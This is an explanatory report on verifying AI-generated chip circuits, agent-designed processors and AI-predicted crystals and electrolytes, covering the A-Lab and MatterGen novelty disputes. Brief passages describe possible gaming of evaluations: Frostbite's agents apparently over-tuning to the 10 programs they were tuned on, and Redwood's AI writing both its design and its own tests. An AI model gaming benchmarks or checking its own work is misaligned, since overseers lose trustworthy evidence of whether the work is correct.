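At the same delay, the learned adders took up to 16.0% less area than existing designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% less for 64-bit numbers. In another comparison, the best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool. NVIDIA's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, though thousands of these may be copies of one design. If each instance were as large as NVIDIA's example, a 64-bit adder, they would together cover about 0.4 square millimetres, or 0.05% of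 Hopper's largest chip.

The repair step is the only safeguard against wrong answers that either account describes. It is a strong one, because the network can only choose between arrangements that add correctly, so a bad choice makes the adder large or slow. But it doesn't cover the software that converts the arrangement into gates, where one bug could affect every adder. An equivalence check on the finished circuit would cover that software too. NVIDIA probably ran one before manufacturing, since the check is routine and adders are easy to prove correct, but it hasn't described doing so.

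### Edits to circuits that already work

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. In 2025 its developers gave it the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind (2025) said the proposed change had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked, and that Google had integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

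The TPU's designers also checked that the edit was correct. Google hasn't said whether they used a formal proof, although one would suit this kind of edit because the old circuit can serve as the reference. Synthesis tools independently found the same saving later in the process, so the finished chip may be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) said that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. His statement includes no measurements or description of how engineers checked the circuit. An unfamiliar structure is harder to review by eye, so a formal proof would be more useful here than for the removal of a few bits.

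In November 2026, OpenAI reported larger changes that its models had made to optimise circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives figures from the report in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced logic gate area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A simple equivalence check doesn't work for this kind of change.

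OpenAI says it confirmed the improvements while testing the manufactured chips. Tests on a working chip are better evidence than a simulation, but they can't replace a proof, because even at billions of operations per second they can cover only a tiny fraction of a multiplier's possible inputs.

OpenAI's models also rewrote circuits for the chipmaker AMD. 凤凰网 reports gains of up to 14% in measures of power, performance and area on important parts of AMD's top graphics chip. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture, and it verified smaller gains on part of a future processor. AMD's involvement makes the results more credible, because it would have to pay for a faulty chip.

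### Processors written by agents

A whole processor is harder to check than an adder. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the instructions a processor must carry out. A basic 32-bit RISC-V processor has 31 registers that programs can write to, and these alone can hold 2^992 combinations of values. Many faults also depend on the order in which instructions arrive.

In the earliest well-known case, in 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two partners had software infer a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using a language model. Halfacree reports in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* that they manufactured the 32-bit RISC-V chip, tested it in a small computer that can run Linux, and found it about as fast as an Intel i486 from some 30 years earlier. It is one of the few AI-designed processors known to have worked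 once manufactured.

Language models came next, and at first they had a lot of help. ChatCPU, a 2024 system, started from a specification and got as far as a RISC-V tape-out. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes agents that split two simple processors into parts, then wrote the code and tests for each part. Engineers guided the agents, especially with debugging and synthesis.

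In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave an agent more freedom. People at their company, Verkor, wrote a 219-word list of requirements for a RISC-V processor called VerCore and supplied Spike, an existing simulator that shows what each RISC-V instruction should do. In 12 hours the agent wrote the design and its tests, fixed the faults it found and produced a finished layout.

The agent tested each module separately, then ran programs on the complete design and compared every result with Spike's. This exposed a serious fault. A processor fetches the next few instructions before it has finished the current one, so when a program jumps elsewhere, the processor must discard the instructions it has already fetched. VerCore carried them out, even though the agent's own design document had called for discarding them. In one test, the third value written should have gone into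 register 2, but the processor wrote a different value into register 5. The agent traced the mismatch to its cause and changed the code.

VerCore matched Spike on the programs the agent tested, but that doesn't prove it runs every program correctly. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so nobody has made the chip. Its estimated speed was 1.48 GHz, a little below the required 1.6 GHz.

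Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, tested their processor on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire electronically to try out a circuit design without manufacturing it. A person set the goals, suggested approaches and approved the work. LLM agents turned a very simple RISC-V core into one that can start three instructions at once and run them out of order. They checked each completed instruction against a reference model written in Python.

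One of the agents' changes reduced the number of clock cycles the processor needed for 10 rounds of CoreMark, a standard test program. Over 8,000 rounds on the FPGA, however, the processor took about 10% more cycles than before the change. Agents found that it slowed down abruptly at round 238 and stayed slow. The cause was the part of the design that predicts when the processor must wait before reading from memory. After a certain error, this predictor always predicted a wait, and because waiting prevented further errors, the prediction never changed. The agents rejected the modified processor and later corrected the predictor.

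Checking instructions against the reference model could not have caught the slowdown, because every answer was right. A full simulation reproduced it, but the result came more than three hours after the FPGA's.

Architect Labs, a US startup, has announced two more ambitious designs. The company says that two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator, and its AI system did the rest in under two weeks. It calls the design "production-worthy". Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, and the industry analyst Jon Peddie describes the project as "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (2026).

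Agents also invented the instruction set for the second design, a processor called Frostbite. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) says people chose 25 test programs, and the agents could tune the design on only 10 of them. The agents' first specification was 141 pages long. The team deleted it after the first version of the circuit showed that many of the specification's figures were physically impossible, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

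On average, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per unit of energy as a conventional core. The ratio was 6.02 on the programs used for tuning and 3.83 on the others. Differences between the programs may partly explain that gap, but over-tuning would also produce it, and the lower figure is the better guide to new software. TechSpot points out that the conventional core was modest and that all the power figures come from models because nobody has made the chip.

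| Processor | What people supplied | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese 32-bit processor | Examples of inputs and outputs | Working silicon |
| ChatCPU's processor | Specification | Tape-out |
| VerCore | 219 words of requirements, Spike | Layout |
| Itoh and Kadomoto's core | Goals, suggestions and approval | FPGA |
| Redwood | Specification | FPGA |
| Frostbite | 25 test programs | Layout |

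### Mistakes in the specification

A proof of equivalence shows that a circuit agrees with its reference under stated assumptions. If the reference or an assumption is wrong, the chip can fail even though the proof succeeded.

When engineers remove unnecessary bits from a circuit, the proof that it still works can depend on an assumption about its inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers can produce results up to 255 × 255 = 65,025, which takes 16 bits. If the rest of the chip never sends it a number above 181, the largest result is 32,761, which fits in 15 bits. An engineer can then remove the top bit and prove that the smaller circuit is equivalent for all the inputs it will receive. If a later version of the chip sends it 182 × 182, the assumption behind the proof no longer holds, and the circuit returns 356 instead of 33,124 because the top bit is missing.

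A requirement that nobody wrote down can also go unmet without failing any check. Krishna and colleagues found that when they left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that gave the right answers but was much slower. When they added the limit, the agent measured the cycles and stayed within it. Their paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the requirements include no interrupt signal, which an operating system normally needs to take control back from a running program. The paper reports no test with Linux. Comparing the processor with Spike on programs like CoreMark would not reveal the omission, because those programs run without interrupts.

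AlphaEvolve's edit was easier to check than any of these processors because it could be compared with a circuit that engineers had already tested. A proof that the two circuits are equivalent shows that the edited one behaves like the original, including any bugs the original still has. A new processor has no tested original, so it needs a different reference. Spike was a good reference for VerCore because other people had written it for other purposes, which made it unlikely to contain the agent's mistakes.

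Tests are a less independent check when the same AI system also writes the design. Peddie reports that Redwood's AI system generated both its logic and its verification material. If the system misread a sentence in the specification, it could build the same mistake into both, and the test would pass. Frostbite's instruction set has no outside reference to check it against, but engineers can still check whether a program that sorts a list or decompresses a file produces the right result.

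Krishna and colleagues expect future teams to write more of their tests before an agent starts designing, and to rely on experienced engineers to set the goals. People would then spend less time looking for faults in the code and more time defining what counts as a fault. They would also need a way to check those definitions, because an agent that designs to the tests will reproduce any mistake the tests contain.

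## Checking that a predicted material exists

To make a predicted crystal, chemists mix the ingredients, heat them, measure the product and decide whether it is the crystal that was predicted. Unlike engineers testing a processor, who can look up what each instruction should do, they have no such reference, because nobody has made the crystal before. In the best-known cases, most of the problems arose in deciding whether the product was the predicted crystal.

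### How a calculation decides that a crystal is stable

Researchers estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. They subtract the energy the same atoms would have as pure elements and divide by the number of atoms. The result is the formation energy, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A more negative value means a more stable arrangement.

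A compound with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might have even lower energy in some other combination. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B at −0.40 eV per atom and AB₃ at −0.60, and a model proposes a new one, AB. A mixture with half its atoms in each known compound has the same overall composition as AB and an energy of −0.50. If AB's calculated energy is −0.48, it is 0.02 eV per atom above the mixture, so it could lower its energy by splitting into the two known compounds. At −0.53 it would be 0.03 below the mixture, and researchers would call it stable.

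In general, the distance is

*E*(compound) − (*f*₁*E*₁ + *f*₂*E*₂ + …)

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the shares of atoms in each competing phase, and the mixture is the one with the lowest energy. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy phases form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound's distance from the hull is the proxy score in most AI searches for materials.

The score describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make it. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite by this measure but lasts indefinitely, because its atoms can't easily rearrange. A compound can also drop off the list of stable materials when someone finds a more stable competitor.

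Databases also sometimes give different energies relative to the hull for the same compound. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 predicted compounds in more than one of three large public databases. For 14 of them, one database placed the compound below the hull of its competitors and another placed it above. For two of the compounds, the values in two databases differed by about 0.1 eV per atom, several times the margins researchers usually rely on.

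### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system announced in November 2023, generated candidate crystals either by altering known crystals or by starting from a chemical formula and searching more randomly for an arrangement of the atoms. A neural network predicted which candidates were stable. The developers checked the promising ones with DFT calculations, then trained the network on the results before the next round. The share of the network's picks that DFT confirmed rose from under 10% to over 80%.

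Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, reported 2.2 million new crystals below the hull as it stood before GNoME. Many of these competed with one another, so only about 380,000 remained on the hull once the developers had added them all. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper on GNoME, gives 48,000 as the number of computationally stable crystals known beforehand.

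The network learned from DFT energies, so the DFT check misses any errors the network picked up from DFT. Merchant and Cubuk also searched the scientific literature and found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is experimental evidence that the method can find compounds that exist.

The figure of 736 doesn't give a success rate, though. Chemists rarely publish a paper about a compound that failed to form, so nobody knows whether they had tried 800 of GNoME's crystals or 8,000. The compounds they chose to make were probably also closer to familiar chemistry than the average entry on the list. The 736 are only about one in 500 of the crystals GNoME predicted to be stable.

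### Two kinds of atom in one position

A DFT calculation needs a definite atom at each position in the crystal. But in real crystals, two metals of similar size and charge may scatter at random over the same set of positions, which chemists call compositional disorder. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of measured structures, have some disorder of this kind.

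Heat favours the random arrangement because there are so many more ways to be random than to be ordered. For a position that holds one metal with probability *x* and another with probability 1 − *x*, the advantage of complete disorder at temperature *T* is

−*kT* [*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)]

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin. For an even mixture at 1,200 K, a typical furnace temperature, this comes to 0.07 eV per mixed position. The ordered crystal wins only if ordering the atoms saves more energy than that, and with two similar metals it often doesn't.

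Hull distances are per atom, so a fair comparison has to count the atoms that don't mix as well. In an oxide with two oxygen atoms for every metal atom, a third of the atoms are in mixed positions, so the advantage from mixing is about 0.024 eV per atom. Many compounds on prediction lists are below the hull by less than this.

Chemists already know many disordered crystals. For example, table salt and potassium chloride can form crystals with sodium and potassium in any proportion. A model that arranges the same atoms in a regular pattern appears to design a new compound, but when chemists heat the ingredients, they may get the known disordered crystal. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) calls such predictions "ordered children" of "disordered parents".

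X-ray diffraction can sometimes distinguish an ordered arrangement of atoms from a disordered one. X-rays scatter from a powdered crystal at particular angles, giving a pattern of peaks. An ordered arrangement usually repeats over a longer distance, which adds peaks or changes their heights. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons are hard to tell apart. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, so in two of Di Gianluca and colleagues' samples the extra peaks would have been at most 0.04% as high as the strongest one.

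### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots make and measure powders. The group said the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, which they have since corrected.

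A program first searched the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, for entries labelled "theoretical" that were on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. The group also compared the targets with Google DeepMind's predictions. It removed compositions that appeared in two collections of earlier experiments, which left 432 candidates, and then removed those likely to react with air, which left 146. Researchers chose the final targets from these based on which ingredients they could readily get.

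Software then proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on similar materials described in more than 24,000 papers. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network identified the crystals in the sample, and another program adjusted a model of the mixture until its calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up less than half the sample, an algorithm used the failed reaction to choose which ingredients to try next.

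The robots tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target. People loaded the ingredients, cleaned sample holders and dealt with breakdowns. They also analysed patterns by hand when the automatic fit was poor.

Some of the failed syntheses led the researchers to errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT had put LaMnO₃ 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although chemists had been making it for years. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would not have looked stable. The researchers traced the failed synthesis of YbMoO₄ to a poor setting in the database's calculations for ytterbium.

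### What outside chemists saw in the patterns

Chemists at Princeton and University College London read the same X-ray patterns and disagreed with the result. They posted a preprint on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the A-Lab paper appeared, and published it in March. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they examined 43 compounds, including two that people had helped the A-Lab to make. In seven cases, the target made up less than half of the sample. The table lists the faults they found in the other 36 compounds, some of which had more than one.

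| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differed from the prediction | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should give a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the proportions. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's structure had a spacing of 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three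 parts magnesium to one part nickel.

For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the distinguishing peak should have been at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees and could not have shown it. Five more targets were ordered versions of lead and antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. They accepted that the laboratory had probably made three targets as predicted, with convincing data for one, but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

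Their main objection was that a good fit to the target doesn't prove the target is there, because a known compound may fit just as well. A chemist has to try the known compounds too, and prefer them unless the data rule them out. Statistical measures of fit can't settle this alone, since a missing small peak can barely change the overall score and still disprove the claim.

People outside the project caught this after publication. The A-Lab's own researchers had noticed disorder in some samples and included disordered structures in the fits, but still counted those samples as successes. The error therefore lay as much in how they defined success as in how they measured the samples. *Nature*'s peer reviewers had also accepted the claim.

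### The reply and the correction

Ceder's group conceded early on that the A-Lab fell short of human standards, but maintained that it offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", as quoted by Leeman and colleagues. The group also said the compounds were new to the A-Lab, meaning its software had not learned from earlier reports of them. Leeman and colleagues replied that this made the paper's title and abstract highly misleading.

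In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and say they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the patterns by hand, and new reviewers had checked this work. The recheck confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four uncertain. The group also dropped one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had contained it by mistake. The corrected result is therefore 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials". A summary line on the PubMed Central copy still gives the old figures of 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets.

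The A-Lab team and its critics were counting different things, so the figure of 36 does not partly vindicate the team on novelty. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success and says that earlier researchers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The team has better data on whether the robots made roughly the intended materials, because it worked from the original measurements, while Leeman and colleagues had to trace the patterns from published graphs. But the correction does not rebut the critics' case on whether the A-Lab discovered anything.

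Checking and correcting the results took longer than producing them. The experiments took 17 days and the outside chemists needed a few weeks, but the paper's readers waited about two years for corrected numbers. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Leeman and colleagues point out that if people still have to analyse every pattern, a robotic laboratory may be no faster overall than a traditional one.

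### How far the problem extends in GNoME's list

The A-Lab's targets were a tiny sample. At its original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, the lab would take about 310 years to try all 380,000 crystals, so critics have had to look for warning signs in the list itself.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, checked a list of predicted materials by reading entries. In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, they reported scant evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. Many entries looked to them like trivial variations on known materials. They thought the prediction method had promise, but that its developers needed more help from people who know crystallography and synthesis. Reading entries can't give an error rate, since two experts can read only a small part of such a list. But it did let them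 spot trivial variations, which the stability score can't rule out because a trivial variation on a known crystal can be stable.

A rough count suggests that disorder could affect much of the list. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to pick out GNoME's most makeable crystals. Of the 55,619 it chose with four elements, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. Of GNoME's 45,195 many-metal crystals in this group, 39,067 had at least two metals whose atoms were within 15% of each other in size. Metals this close in size might share positions but don't always, so the count is an upper bound on one kind of fault and doesn't show how many predictions are false.

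In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from a compound's chemical formula whether it will be disordered, then applied it to collections of predicted materials. According to a University of Bayreuth statement, the vast majority of materials in one of these collections could behave quite differently in practice from the predictions. This still uses one model's predictions to check another's, although the disorder model was trained on measured crystals, which gives it some independence.

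### MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, proposes crystal structures that should have a property the user specifies. For the main laboratory test, the developers specified a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. They selected TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and collaborators made it. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, about 15% below the target.

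The developers knew about the disorder problem and had built a check for it into their comparison with known structures. They reported that tantalum and chromium were mixed at random in the sample, but still presented the material as new.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material MatterGen predicted was already known. Chemists first described it in 1971, as a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and worked out its structure in 1972. The oxygen atoms' positions look different in MatterGen's description and the earlier one, but they match after a quarter turn of the crystal. The 1972 structure was in the reference list that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and the training data contained several ordered versions of the same compound.

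MatterGen's proposal had twice as much chromium as tantalum, a composition that nobody had reported. Juelsholt accepts that the composition is new but calls it one more point in a known series of mixtures. The sample may not have had that composition. The published fit gave the atoms no thermal motion, which is physically impossible, and an error in the assumed motion distorts the calculated proportions of the two metals. When Juelsholt refitted the data with realistic motion, the metals were 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the previously known compound than to the prediction. The refit also showed that the sample was about 10% chromium oxide by weight, compared with 2% in the original analysis. Juelsholt warns that the new composition could be off too, because the developers did not describe the X-ray instrument.

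The stiffness result only partly holds up. A value within 15% of the 200 GPa target is decent for a first attempt, and the model had no laboratory measurement of the old compound's stiffness to copy. But that compound's measured bulk modulus is 181 GPa, so a search of the existing literature could have found something closer to the target.

A single crystallographer, Juelsholt, discovered this using data that Microsoft had put online, and presented the finding in a seminar on 21 November 2025, ten months after the *Nature* paper. Juelsholt also looked through MatterGen's other public predictions and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had said were probably disordered. Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, so the article doesn't include their side. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites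 the reanalysis as a sign that disorder remains difficult for generative models, even when their developers try to allow for it.

### Synthesis tests in 2025 and 2026

None of these disputes shows how often a predicted compound forms when a chemist tries to make it. To measure that, researchers have to choose a list of compounds in advance, try to make every one and report the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, did this with 34 three-element compounds from the public databases. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. The table compares their results with those of the A-Lab and three other tests they describe.

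| Test | Targets | Formed | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues (2025) | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The share of predicted materials that researchers made ranges from none to nearly all, depending heavily on who picked the targets and how. Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood family of compounds and did their own calculations for each set of elements. Their purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in the Florida study. Narayan and colleagues used a similar method on sulphides and selenides and made nothing they had predicted.

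In the Florida study, ten targets formed disordered versions of the prediction and 11 separated into other compounds, mostly known ones. One formed a different kind of mixture, and the researchers couldn't identify the products of the remaining four. The databases contain both conventional and machine-learning predictions, and the results don't separate the two. The results are best read as a test of the stability score that AI generators also depend on.

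Other chemists had already reported three of the eight compounds that formed. The researchers had tried to exclude known compounds before they started, mainly by relying on database labels, and found the earlier papers only when they searched more thoroughly after making the samples. One of the three, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had marked it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had used to pick its targets.

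Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for filters that would have predicted the failures. Jakob and colleagues' model put the chance of disorder above 50% for 14 of the targets, and none of these formed. Eleven targets had less than a 20% chance of disorder, were below the hull in one database and passed a calculation of whether the atoms' vibrations would pull the structure apart. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The separation is too clean to be luck, but the researchers chose this combination of filters after they had the results. The combination needs to be tested on new targets before anyone relies on its success rate of eight in 11.

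The researchers also checked for disorder before publication instead of afterwards. They identified the compounds in each sample by hand, then ran a program that compared the sample's pattern with known structures, predicted structures and a disordered version of every ordered structure. Anthropic's Claude helped write the code, run the fits and search the literature, while the researchers made the final decision on each structure.

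For three of the 34 samples, the ordered and disordered models fitted equally well, and the researchers counted all three as disordered. Neutron diffraction could probably show whether the two containing iron and cobalt are ordered, because iron and cobalt nuclei scatter neutrons quite differently. But it requires a reactor or a particle accelerator, so a laboratory like the A-Lab can't just add it to an eight-minute scan.

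## From a laboratory sample to a material in use

A chemist can identify a new crystal from less than a gram of powder, but a battery maker needs tonnes of it. Every batch has to behave like the last, and keep doing so for years inside a product that may get hot or damp. The table lists the usual steps from powder to product, with rough times that vary a lot between industries.

| Step | Faults it can find | Typical time |
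|---|---|---|
| Repeat synthesis | A result that depended on one laboratory or one bottle of ingredients | Weeks to months |
| Scale-up | Uneven heating, impurities, high cost | One to several years |
| Ageing and safety tests | Slow decay, fire, toxicity | Months to years |
| Chemical registration | Hazards to workers, the public or the environment | Months to years |
| Industry qualification | Failure alongside the customer's other parts | Months to years |
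| Buyer's trial | Problems in everyday use | Months |

### What the steps involve

Many AI-proposed materials come without a recipe for making them, because it is much harder to compute how readily a material forms than how stable it is, as Nguyen explains in *Materials are Mission Critical to the Sustainability Transition*. The startup Discovered Materials asked seven language models to find insulating materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the calculations, but only one produced a candidate with a plausible synthesis route, according to the company's *Material Discovery Bench*. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that more data alone won't close this gap and that developers need to combine AI with chemical knowledge.

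Making a material in larger batches can change it even when the recipe stays the same. Heat takes roughly 100 times as long to reach the middle of a powder bed that is ten times as thick, so the middle may react differently from the edges. Engineers may have to spread the powder thinly, stir it or find another recipe.

Ageing tests have to squeeze years into weeks. Engineers usually heat the material to speed up the reactions that damage it, then multiply the test time by

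exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*(use) − 1/*T*(test))]

where *E* is the energy barrier of the damaging reaction, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a coolant will run at 50 °C and engineers test it for 1,000 hours at 100 °C. If *E* is 0.7 eV, the test represents about 3.3 years of use. If *E* is really 0.5 eV, it represents only 1.3 years. A coolant can therefore pass the test and still wear out early because someone assumed the wrong barrier.

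In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a chemical that isn't on the national inventory. The EPA can let the company go ahead, restrict the chemical's use, demand tests or ban it. Its reviews often take longer than the 90 days. The company must hand over the safety data it has, but the law sets no standard list of tests to run first. The agency often has to estimate toxicity from similar chemicals and computer models.

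The EU's REACH regulation puts more of the work on the company. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it, and the data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Collecting the data can take years. The European Chemicals Agency then has three weeks to check that the file is complete, but it examines only some files in depth. Both laws relax their requirements for small research quantities, so a laboratory sample may exist for years before a regulator looks at it.

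Qualification tests the material together with everything around it. A coolant that is harmless alone may soften a rubber seal or slowly corrode solder. Batteries have similar problems. Sandia National Laboratories' *As solid-state batteries near commercialization, plenary highlights safety research* (2026) describes a June 2026 talk in which Loraine Torres-Castro discussed fire and heat risks that arise from interactions within solid-state batteries. A safety test on one ingredient could easily miss these risks.

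### The Microsoft battery electrolyte

In January 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, announced a new solid electrolyte. An electrolyte carries ions between a battery's electrodes. Most lithium batteries use a flammable liquid, and a solid that did the same job could make them safer.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) searched for new materials by swapping elements in known crystals and filtering the resulting candidates (*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*).

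| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Elements swapped in known crystals | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Contains enough lithium and blocks electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstands a battery's voltages | 583 |
| Lithium moves fast enough in simulation | 147 |
| Light, soft and free of five unwanted elements | 23 |

Machine-learning models did the early filtering, and slower physical simulations checked the remaining candidates. People chose the filters and set the thresholds. Their voltage limits were so strict that most known solid electrolytes would have failed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the search probably rejected good candidates too.

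The researchers picked four compounds to make, three from the final 23 and one that had passed only some of the filters. They ground chloride powders together by hand, pressed them into pellets and heated them for five hours. Three of the four attempts produced a known form of Li₃YCl₆. One of those three targets, Li₅YCl₈, contains the same atoms as one unit of Li₃YCl₆ and two of lithium chloride, so it had an obvious way to decompose into them. The calculations had put all four targets slightly above the convex hull, by 0.015 to 0.039 eV per atom. Na₂LiYCl₆, the only one that appeared to form as predicted, was the closest to the hull.

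At 100 °C, Na₂LiYCl₆ had a measured conductivity of 0.0022 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). A rough extrapolation to room temperature, using the measured energy barrier of 0.6 eV, gives about 0.00003 mS/cm, some 4,000 times below the 0.12 mS/cm that simulations had predicted for that temperature.

Part of the gap may come from the simulation, which the team ran at 700 to 1,000 kelvin before extrapolating the results to 300. The sample was also a pressed powder, while the simulated crystal was perfect. *Discovery helps explain why solid-state batteries often fail* (Winn, 2026) describes research that found electrical imbalances between the crystals in a solid electrolyte that hurt a battery's performance. A simulation of one perfect crystal leaves out such imbalances.

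Chen and colleagues say that adding lithium raised the conductivity more than a hundredfold over the parent compound, Na₃YCl₆, but the two figures they give, 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ siemens per centimetre, differ by a factor of about 37. Better electrolytes already existed. In 2018, other researchers had measured about 0.5 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature for Li₃YCl₆, the unintended product of the three failed attempts, making it a far better conductor than the new compound. The University of Maryland's *New Oxyhalide Electrolyte Breaks Barriers for Solid-State Battery Performance* reports a record of 13.7 mS/cm.

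The new material's main attraction was that it needed less lithium, up to 70% less according to Microsoft. Vijay Murugesan of PNNL said the sodium and lithium ions "seem to help each other", as quoted in eeNews Europe's *Solid state battery electrolyte enables sodium and lithium battery*. In the published measurements, however, conductivity kept rising as the team replaced sodium with lithium. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors* (2025) reports a separate simulation in which adding sodium also lowered conductivity significantly. In this family of compounds, using less lithium seems to produce a worse electrolyte.

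The project took less than nine months from the search to a working prototype battery, including under 80 hours of computer screening. The researchers cautioned at the time that the material might not work at scale, and PNNL was still trying to bring it up to published benchmarks, Utility Dive reported.

Scale-up would have been difficult even with a better conductor. The team measured conductivity on 110 milligrams of powder, and supplying a large battery with 11 kilograms would take 100,000 times as much. Humidity also damaged the samples during X-ray measurements, although the team had prepared them in sealed boxes of argon. Battery factories use dry rooms, which let in more moisture than those boxes do. *Investigating Dry Room Compatibility of Chloride Solid State Electrolytes* treats stability in such rooms as a test of whether chlorides can be scaled up.

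The peer-reviewed version, *Accelerating Computational Materials Discovery with Machine Learning and Cloud High-Performance Computing*, came out in mid-2024. There seems to be no public record since then of a pilot, a sale or a decision to stop. The conductivity test exposed a specific weakness, but without evidence that anyone dropped the compound because of it, the case counts as an unexplained stop rather than one caused by the test.

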